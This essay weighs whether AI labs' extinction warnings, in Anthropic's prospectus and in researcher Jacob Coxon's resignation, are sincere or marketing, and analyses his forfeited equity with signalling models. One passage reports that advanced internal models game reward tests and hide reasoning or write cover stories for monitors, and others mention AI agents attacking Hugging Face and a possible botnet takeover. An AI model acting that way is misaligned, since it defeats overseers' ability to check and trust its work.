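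His point about the passive voice matters because "concerns have been raised" commits Anthropic only to the claim that somebody is worried. Hubinger's posts alone make that claim true, whatever the managers think and whether or not the danger is real. The sentence also gives no probability, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Direct Message News made a similar point about readers who treat the prospectus as a confession. Anthropic wrote that serious people, including some of its own staff, think systems of this kind could end humanity if safeguards fail, not that its AI will do so.

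Carpenter found "playful euphemisms and comical understatements" in the filing, along with 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful". He suspected that corporate defence lawyers were involved, which is unsurprising because corporate lawyers write these documents.

Anthropic's warnings are extraordinary for a company going public but subdued compared with what its own people say elsewhere, so Mills and Mowshowitz are both right. The second comparison is more useful for assessing the marketing charge, because the speaker is roughly the same and the audience is different.

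### From extinction to "our business"

People who followed the listing had expected something like this. In a September spoof, Semafor imagined lawyers writing that there was "no guarantee" that the company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse. State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability, and would avoid Hubinger's terms.

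The prediction was mostly right. The passages that Ortutay quotes tend to start with a danger to the world and end with a danger to Anthropic. For example, if its models improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, the company expects more safety incidents, regulatory intervention or harm to its reputation, which "could adversely affect our business".

A prospectus is supposed to explain how investors might lose money, so it has to present the possible loss of control over AI as a problem for the business, even if that sounds callous. A manager who feared extinction would have to write it in much the same way. The wording therefore shows little about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

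The translation was also incomplete, since the filing kept the words "existential risks to humanity". State of AI had argued that describing the danger in the terms Anthropic's staff used would give critics and plaintiffs a damaging admission, while leaving it out would put Hubinger on record contradicting the filing. Anthropic avoided both problems by attributing the concern to unnamed people "within our organization", which covers Hubinger's statement without requiring the company to agree with him.

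Critics used even this limited version. After the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become entangled with the public markets, and later called on the SEC to protect investors.

### How well the marketing charge fits

If warnings help to sell shares, we might expect to find them in the parts of the prospectus meant to attract buyers, tied to the technology's power. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders contains such a warning. They wrote that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." The claim that warnings help to sell shares depends on investors inferring power from danger, and Anthropic's founders presented that inference to investors themselves. Ortutay goes further, calling the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential Anthropic's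 "main selling point".

Recursive self-improvement fits the benefit claim even better. In Mowshowitz's reading, this "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. The physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark complained on the day of the listing that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about this process while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Anthropic did present one development as both a hazard and a reason to buy, but the reason to buy is faster research, which an investor can want without having heard that it might kill everyone.

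The rest of the filing fits the marketing charge less well. Anthropic described AI's benefits in much grander language than its dangers, predicting that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had. It also wrote that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, which is a claim that safety sells, not fear. Like Amodei's optimism just before pricing, this is odd behaviour for a company that thinks fear sells its shares. The claim that Anthropic benefits from the warnings could still be true, because investors had already heard louder ones elsewhere, but then the prospectus is not evidence for it.

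The staging claim is harder to test here, because it could explain almost any wording. Critics could read a prominent warning as publicity continued through the sale, or a faint one as a sign that Anthropic plays down the danger where it could be held liable for its statements. The contrast between Anthropic's public promises and its filing somewhat fits the second reading. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The version that Reuters saw described frequent, overlapping model releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Yet when Amodei rang the opening bell on 19 November, he promised to pace AI development, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its safety.

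Legal caution explains that contrast just as well. Any sensible lawyer would discourage a company from promising shareholders an open-ended delay, or from stating an unprovable fear as a fact. A cautious lawyer would also put a warning about catastrophe in the prospectus of a company whose managers privately thought the idea was silly, if enough of their staff believed it. So neither the mild wording nor the presence of the warning proves whether Anthropic's leaders were bluffing or sincere.

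Extinction is also a strange subject for a document shaped by fear of lawsuits, because it would leave no shareholders to sue. The law gives Anthropic a strong reason to warn about disasters that people would survive, such as a large cyberattack, but much less reason to warn about extinction, unless omitting it would make the rest of the filing misleading. After Hubinger's posts, omitting it might well have done so.

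The drafts are a better test of the charge than the finished text. A company must publish its confidential drafts along with the filing, so critics can compare what Anthropic wrote in June with what it wrote in October. If the existential warning was already in the first draft, Coxon's thread did not prompt it. If lawyers added it in September, the timing would look more suspicious, though Hubinger's posts would still be the most likely reason.

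## Whether the people giving the warnings believe them

The prospectus cannot settle the insincerity claim. Better evidence comes from what people in the industry have said elsewhere, and from how they behave.

### What Hubinger and Amodei said

When Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, Evan Hubinger agreed with him, writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance as above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on course to find one.

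City AM reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His admission that the plan is missing counts against a cynical reading of this as a sales pitch for a product that is safe today and will be immensely powerful tomorrow. He leads the research that is supposed to produce the plan, so he was saying publicly that his own work was behind, which people seldom make up.

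Other staff at the labs supported Coxon over the next day. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported. Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

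These posts differ enough to make a shared script unlikely. But their writers work in the same small field and could see that others had already spoken, so the posts are not independent evidence. paddo borrows Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a "preference cascade", in which people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see that others share it. If that is right, the posts revealed beliefs that people already held. Some people may also have joined in because agreeing with Coxon had suddenly become easy.

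Amodei answered at greater length on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that more capable agents would repeat the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Readers will be able to check that forecast by September 2027, so someone who only wanted an impressive threat would have been wiser to leave out the timeframe.

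The next day Amodei gave television interviews. CBS News ran one of them, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), under his remark that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He presumably meant that the industry had played down the danger. Critics who call the warnings insincere also think the industry lies, but by exaggerating the danger.

Anthropic's corporate statement was much milder. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The spokesperson pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when Anthropic should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. The quoted remarks do not mention extinction, even though the press office had an audience of millions that week. It probably would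 have mentioned extinction if it thought doing so helped sell shares.

### Before there was anything to sell

Some of these fears predate the companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit. Its founding announcement was milder than Altman's blog post, saying only that human-level AI could do enormous damage if built or used badly.

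Altman had no product to advertise in 2015, since OpenAI did not sell one until 2020. But his project needed donors and researchers, and a frightening problem helps attract both. The email is better evidence because he wrote it in private, and it became public only years later, through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It also shows that "someone worse will build it" was part of the reasoning behind OpenAI before it was founded. Altman's sincerity in 2015 does not guarantee that he was still sincere in 2026, when he had much more to sell.

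Amodei's record is also long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he joined the field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He links to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions did not mention vases. The paper shows that he was already interested in machines that pursue the wrong goal, but not that he feared extinction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he had left OpenAI because its leaders did not take such concerns seriously enough. He was OpenAI's competitor by then, so this account also flattered his own company.

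Researchers outside the labs had similar worries before ChatGPT appeared. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%. Only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. Still, Hubinger's estimate is not drastically different from what researchers in his field gave four years earlier.

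### People with no shares in the labs

Many people with no AI to sell repeat the warnings, which they would have little reason to do if the warnings were only a way to sell it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside two academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the three most cited living scientists in AI. The third, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI. The day after Coxon's thread, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

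Nate Soares goes further than any of them. He is president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the essay that Zeteo paired with the one by Marx. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote a 2025 bestseller arguing that anyone who builds superhuman AI with current methods will kill everyone. Soares has interests of his own, since his institute needs donations and he has a book to sell. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by offering readers 1,000 free electronic copies. But Soares wants governments to stop the work that Anthropic's shareholders are paying for, so it would be odd for him to be marketing on their behalf.

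This shows that people reach these conclusions without a financial interest in an AI lab, so critics need some further reason to think that the labs' own staff are pretending. It does not prove that Hubinger or Amodei is sincere, since an executive could cynically borrow an argument that Soares believes.

#### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, another group of outsiders attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, two or three sentences with a long list of signatures. They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

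The Center for AI Safety, which also organised the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, made three charges against Anthropic, listed in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). It said Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its responsible scaling policy. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the same policy in the company's defence in September.

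Soares signed, but so did the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories had a stake in the matter, including a co-founder of xAI and several heads of other technology companies. So the signatures are poor evidence that AI might kill everyone. They are better evidence that Anthropic's critics could agree that the company profits from its reputation for safety.

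The signatories did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of faking their fears. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned against any firm that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is a charge of self-deception. David Krueger also signed, though he had told Canadian legislators that the story of a corporate PR stunt was false. He could consistently do both, because a company can exploit a fear that its staff really have.

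### What staff say anonymously

Coxon had written that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than in the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) offers some support. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, it reports that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful models they had built. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

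Their reasons were technical. The labs improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before acting, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them.

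People who speak anonymously cannot gain followers or book deals from it. A press office is also unlikely to have planted this story, in which several employees complained that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and those who knew most about the unreleased models feared that their bosses would choose profits over safety. But unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and talking to a reporter is not really private. The claim that a model is too powerful to release is also the one that OpenAI's critics called a publicity stunt in 2019. Internal messages that nobody expected to be published, like Altman's email to Musk, would be stronger evidence.

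Mills's sources also disagree with Marks, who wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Mills's sources are right, executives may be less worried than their essays suggest, which would be mildly insincere. But employees who want their bosses to stop will naturally find them too relaxed. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

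### Why they keep building

The journalist Thompson (2026) began *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* by asking why people are building something they think could destroy the world. Their continued work on it is the strongest evidence for the insincerity claim. On 28 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic also continued to develop new models, although both companies had paused some training to investigate incidents.

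Their proposals for a slowdown would also require rather little of them. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second depends on rival companies and the third on foreign governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated version would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

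Anthropic went a little further on 30 November. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. Both measures applied whether or not anyone else followed. But Parekh (2026) pointed out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

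In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop the car. He now thought 85 km/h was a more accurate comparison than 50. If six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, as he assumed, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

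#### The case for careful developers

Amodei answers that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. He believes that if Anthropic stopped, others would continue and the world would be less safe. In his second essay he described a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can copy and shows that careful practices are possible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

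Whether or not he is right, someone who accepts his argument can fear AI and still help build it. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of extinction at 10% with Anthropic in the race. One thinks the risk would be 12% if the company stopped, and the other thinks it would be 8%. The first should stay and the second should resign, though they are equally afraid. Hubinger and Coxon may disagree in roughly this way. Anthropic's continued building is much better evidence of whether its staff think the company reduces the risk than of how dangerous they think AI is.

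Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took the same view, calling the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. Seymour objected, in the essay that called doom warnings a sales pitch, that the risk has become the justification for taking it. This is a good objection, because the more frightening AI looks, the more important it seems that a careful company should lead, so bad news about the technology never counts against building it. Amodei did write that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but he did not describe what would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

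#### The shares

Staff who warn about AI also hold shares, which gives them a possible, but probably small, reason to exaggerate. Even if a post raised the price by 0.1%, an employee with $10 million of Anthropic stock would gain only $10,000, and would risk annoying an employer who pays them far more than that. Keeping the shares doesn't show that an employee is lying about the danger either, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% still sees a 90% chance of being able to spend the money.

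In a post that Zeteo reproduced, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody can offer him that trade, so his willingness to make it is untested. He also wrote, with an expletive, that he and his colleagues were simply scared, and that this was not "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo asked whether they would still feel that way once the listing brought in billions.

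The shares matter more for their indirect effect on judgement. Nobody can observe what would happen to the world if Anthropic stopped, so its staff have to guess, and they would lose a great deal of money if they guessed that stopping was safer. Pay of that size can bias even an honest person.

### How sincere belief can serve an employer

A company can issue warnings that suit it without anyone lying, if it hires people who already believe them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. People who think AI is harmless have less reason to choose Anthropic, and people who think nobody should build it will mostly stay away. Many of the company's employees therefore believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic should build it.

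Pay and promotion then reinforce the pattern. People who decide the second belief is wrong tend to leave, as Coxon did, and those who still hold it stay and get promoted. This could explain Marks's observation that senior staff are more worried, although they may also know more about the models. It also makes agreement among Anthropic's staff weaker evidence that they are right, because the company has selected for that agreement since it began.

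The final step is to let employees speak. Marks and Wang both wrote in a personal capacity, which allowed them to say what the corporate statement left out. Zeteo mocked Wang for this because her first sentence named both her current and former employers. Anthropic gains from the arrangement even if nobody designed it. Its spokesperson can reassure customers about safeguards while its researchers show the public and other researchers that people at the company take the danger seriously. Silencing the researchers would damage the reputation that attracted them to Anthropic.

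Executives' warnings can also be sincere and still help the company. When Amodei published his long essay on AI's dangers in January, Quartz called it a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only lab worrying publicly. Even if he meant every word, the essay would have positioned the company just as well.

### What sincerity changes

The evidence gives very little support to the claim that the warnings are insincere, at least for the researchers. They have given specific and embarrassing reasons for their fears, in public and anonymously, and critics have not produced a message in which one of them admits to pretending. The evidence that executives are sincere is weaker because they have more to gain and choose their words more carefully, but Altman's 2015 email makes it hard to believe his fear began as a sales technique. An executive may well exaggerate one danger or understate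 another, but that is a much less serious accusation than faking the fear entirely.

Sincerity is weaker evidence against the claim that the warnings were staged, because people also plan the release of things they believe. Coxon certainly planned his. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before his thread, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which reporters receive a story early and agree to hold it. The timing suggests that Coxon had help with publicity, but not that the help came from the company he was denouncing.

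The benefit claim is slightly stronger, because an audience is more likely to believe a frightened engineer than an advertisement. Investors may even have rewarded Anthropic's caution. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway, but investors evidently did not mind that the company was worried enough to slow down a little.

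None of this makes the fears correct. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) accepted that AI systems had caused serious incidents and wanted tighter oversight as a result, but did not think the record justified panic. They disagree with Hubinger about what AI systems can do, and his honesty cannot settle that question.

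## What Coxon gave up and what he kept

On 9 September, the day after his thread, Coxon answered the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's shares for profit. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, explaining that he had left before any of his equity vested, or became his to keep. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he said that staff had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. Mills added that Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

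Coxon is the source for the terms of the Anthropic equity. None of the published accounts gives the size of his grant or of his OpenAI holding, and neither he nor the companies appear to have disclosed either figure since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he passed up a hundred thousand dollars or several million.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon would not profit if his statements inflated Anthropic's value, but left out the OpenAI shares. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, mentioned them but wrote that Coxon had "no financial incentive left in staying at Anthropic". This is nearly the reverse of what he told Mills. He had a strong financial incentive to stay two more months, and because he didn't, he had no Anthropic shares whose price he might want to raise.

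### Vesting and the cliff

Companies pay people partly in equity to give them a reason to stay. A typical grant vests over four years, a little every month or quarter. Most grants also have a cliff, a minimum period of service before any equity vests, so an employee who leaves earlier gets no shares. At the cliff, the shares for all the months served so far vest at once.

*OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) gives the usual cliff as one year, after which the first 25% of the grant vests. AI labs have been shortening theirs as they compete for the same few researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI halved its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the cliff, so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change. The six-month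 cliff Coxon described is therefore believable, and more generous than usual.

An invented grant shows what leaving early costs. Suppose Anthropic promised a researcher $4 million of shares, vesting evenly over 48 months with a six-month cliff. The amount that vests at six months is

6/48 × $4 million = $500,000.

A researcher who leaves after four months receives none of this. They give up the $500,000 they would have received by staying two more months, and the chance to earn the other $3.5 million over the following three and a half years.

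The cliff makes those two months unusually valuable. The grant normally pays about $83,000 a month, but a researcher at month four can collect $500,000 by working two more months, or $250,000 a month. About $333,000 of the $500,000 is for the four months they have already worked, and they could have resigned and kept it if the grant had vested monthly without a cliff.

The $3.5 million is less clearly a loss, because the researcher would have had to work until 2030 to get all of it and can earn money elsewhere in the meantime. The actual loss is the difference in pay between the two jobs, which for Coxon could still be large. Goertzel (2026) reports in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast "AI 2027". In an interview with Wired, which Gizmodo summarised, he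 also mentioned working for an auditing or transparency agency. Such jobs seldom pay as well as training models at a leading lab, though Gizmodo was surely right that after the thread he had more of them to choose from.

#### What "forfeited" means

Coxon did not own any shares, though the headline on Mills's interview, which said that he "gave up his equity", could suggest that he owned some and handed them back. In a share plan, an employee who leaves for any reason automatically forfeits unvested equity, and the company keeps the shares.

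Coxon passed up pay he had not finished earning, much like a worker who resigns in October and misses a Christmas bonus. Some of the bonus would have rewarded work the worker had already done, so the loss is real, but the employer did not owe them the money yet.

### How much the shares might have been worth

A company usually converts the dollar value of a grant into a fixed number of shares at the start, so the grant's value then moves with the share price. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion in July, as Haranas (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, and its valuation had risen by about half by the time of the offering. If the price of each share also rose by half, the $500,000 in the example would have become $750,000, and the whole grant would have become $6 million. (The price of a share usually rises a little less than the valuation,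 because a company that sells new shares adds the cash it raises to its value.)

The value of Coxon's equity also depends on whether he held options or shares. Kanchwala wrote that he had "stock options", but Mills referred only to equity and stock. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes at the start, so its holder gains only if the share price rises above that. If the price rose by half, options on $500,000 of shares would bring in $250,000, while the shares would be worth $750,000. If the price did not rise, the options would bring in nothing.

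Either sum would be much smaller after tax. The United States taxes an employee's shares as income, and a highly paid researcher in California would lose roughly half of the $750,000 to federal and state taxes, leaving about $375,000.

Coxon would also have had to wait before selling. By his account, his first shares would have vested in about early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th. But companies that go public usually bar their staff from selling at first, often for 180 days, which in this case would have lasted until mid-May 2027. If the price fell by 30% during the wait, the $375,000 would shrink to $262,500, about half of the original $500,000, and if the price doubled, it would grow to $750,000, one and a half times the original.

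### Six weeks or four months?

Critics also disputed how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Tenbarge wrote that he had reportedly been there for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", linking to an X post by Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry. Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks an ideological movement orchestrated the publicity around the resignation, noted that reports ranged from six weeks to four months.

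Four months is more likely to be right. It fits with Mills also reporting that Coxon left two months before a six-month cliff. Gizmodo, citing Business Insider, says he was at Anthropic for "a matter of months", which would be an odd way to describe six weeks, and Tenbarge's wording is consistent with four months. Nobody seems to have published a document showing when he started, so the figure still depends largely on his own account, but Anthropic knows the date and could easily have corrected him.

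Coxon would have left without any Anthropic shares in either case, but the length of his stay affects how tempting it was to wait. After six weeks, the researcher in the example would have had to work another four and a half months to collect $500,000, or about $111,000 a month. After four months, the remaining two months would have been worth $250,000 each. Coxon's version therefore makes leaving look like a bigger sacrifice. That is a reason to want confirmation of it, but hardly a reason to prefer a second-hand figure that its own source hedged.

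### The OpenAI shares

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including the model GPT-4o. When he moved to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, he had been at OpenAI for more than two years, well past the one-year vesting cliff that OpenAI still had when he joined. If he had an ordinary four-year grant, more than half of it would have vested.

Coxon's OpenAI shares could easily be worth more than anything he would have received from Anthropic in November. OpenAI's valuation was below $100 billion throughout 2023, and the company was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in the month he resigned. OpenAI has issued many new shares since 2023, so each old one has risen by less than those figures suggest, but shares granted that year should still have multiplied in value. But OpenAI has occasionally arranged for staff to sell shares to investors, and Coxon may have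 sold most of his.

Coxon's remark about "juicing up" a valuation was only about Anthropic. If his thread convinced investors that AI was more powerful than they had thought, OpenAI's shares would gain value too. He could also gain by driving customers away from Anthropic, since many would presumably go to OpenAI. A cynic could therefore argue that he chose to denounce a company whose losses would benefit him financially.

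But the thread would have been a poor way to help OpenAI. Coxon criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, so an investor who believed him would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI's management.

His proposals would probably reduce the value of his shares too. At a Stanford event on 9 November, about when his first Anthropic shares would have vested, Coxon told around 200 people that governments should allow no more than 5% of AI computing to go to training. He suggested that an international agency could enforce the limit by monitoring chips (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). The limit would save OpenAI money on training, but the company's valuation depends heavily on the expectation that it will keep producing better models. The limit is also much stricter than anything the labs have offered to accept, and someone who wanted to raise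 OpenAI's share price would be unlikely to propose it.

OpenAI's shareholders also cannot rely on its chief executive to put the share price first. In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Dina (2026) reports Altman telling Vanity Fair that if the price drops, "then it falls". Until OpenAI goes public, Coxon can probably sell his shares only when the company permits it.

If Coxon owns $2 million of OpenAI stock, the thread would have had to raise OpenAI's value by 25% to make up for the $500,000 of Anthropic shares in the example. That is $350 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September. If he owns $20 million, a rise of 2.5%, or $35 billion, would be enough. Even the smaller rise is a lot to expect from a post that attacks the company.

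The valuation OpenAI was seeking later fell by about 11%. If the drop reflected the real value of its shares, a $2 million holding would have lost roughly $214,000. There is no good evidence that Coxon caused the cut, but he would have shared in the loss.

The OpenAI stake therefore probably gave Coxon a reason to keep quiet, not to warn people. But some of his money still depended on what investors thought of AI, and the size of the stake matters. At Stanford he complained that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price", Grayson reported. Since Coxon judges other people's statements by their investments, he should say how much of OpenAI he owns.

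### Daniel Kokotajlo and others who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, made a different kind of sacrifice. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. By then his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth.

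OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company, and a provision in the papers let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff without cancelling anything. Their equity consisted of "profit participation units", which entitled them to a share of future profits. In practice they could sell these units only in sales that OpenAI organised, so anyone the company excluded would have no way to turn theirs into cash.

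The papers became public in May 2024 and caused an outcry. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He also said the provision should never have been in the documents. OpenAI released former staff from the promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million that he had already earned and in the end lost none of it. Coxon was certain to lose shares, but only ones he had not yet earned, and nobody has said how many. OpenAI was in effect offering Kokotajlo $1.7 million for his silence, and he turned it down so that he could speak. But Coxon would have lost his Anthropic shares even if he had resigned without saying why.

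Kokotajlo also gave up unvested equity when he left, as almost everyone who resigns from an AI lab does. If his grant vested over four years, about half of it had not yet vested. Reporters seldom mention this part of his loss, though it is the part most like Coxon's.

Most of the well-known people who left AI labs over safety had been there long enough to own shares. Mills contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Miles Brundage left his policy job at OpenAI in 2024 after six years. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after more than three years. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month and presumably began earning equity there.

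With the invented grant, someone who leaves after three years keeps $3 million of shares and gives up $1 million, while someone who leaves after four months gives up all $4 million. The person who keeps $3 million still has a reason to care about their former employer's share price. Coxon left Anthropic with no shares after four months, but he had the same reason to care about OpenAI's share price, because he had kept shares from more than two years there, during which the company's value had risen enormously.

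## What the lost shares say about Coxon's credibility

Anyone can post a warning about the end of the world for free, so a warning that cost its author money seems more trustworthy. That is presumably why Mills wrote that the disclosure about Coxon's equity "raises the stakes" on his resignation. How much more trustworthy the loss should make Coxon depends on who else would have given up the same amount.

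### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In their model, one person has information that a second person needs to make a decision, but the two prefer slightly different decisions. The second person knows their preferences differ and allows for that when interpreting what the first person says.

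Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an expert learns the true value. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while the expert wants them 0.1 higher. If the public believed the expert's number, the expert would overstate the danger by 0.1, so the public can't take the number literally.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the expert says "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. The public responds to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with precautions of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An expert who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. An expert who finds a smaller danger prefers the response to "low", and one who finds a larger danger prefers the response to "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

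If the expert wants precautions to be 0.25 or more above the true danger, the public can learn nothing from any message. So cheap talk can be informative only when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, and even then the listener should trust the general message more than the exact figures. Readers had good reason to ignore Coxon if they thought he was trying to raise the price of his own shares, but if they thought he mainly wanted people to survive, they had reason to listen, though perhaps not to rely on his date of 2027.

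Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than words. Employers in his model can't tell which applicants are able. Suppose they will pay a graduate $100,000 more over a career, and a degree costs an able student $60,000 in money and effort but a less able student $120,000. Only able students gain by getting the degree, so it identifies them even if the course taught them nothing. If the degree cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

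A costly signal therefore has to be a greater loss, or bring less in return, for people who lack the trait. The shares Coxon gave up were worth the same whether or not he meant what he said. His resignation is informative because a sincere person would get to stop doing work that they think may kill people, which someone only pretending to be afraid would not value. But a pretender who wanted fame would also get something in return, so the resignation is weaker evidence against that motive.

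### How far the loss should change people's minds

Some invented numbers show how much could follow from the loss. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers who have not yet reached their cliff warn the public about AI. Half of them are sincere, and the other half are serving their own interests. If 30% of the sincere ones and 5% of the self-interested ones would quit before the cliff, then 150 sincere people and 25 self-interested people quit. The probability that any one of these quitters is sincere is

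150 ÷ (150 + 25) ≈ 86%.

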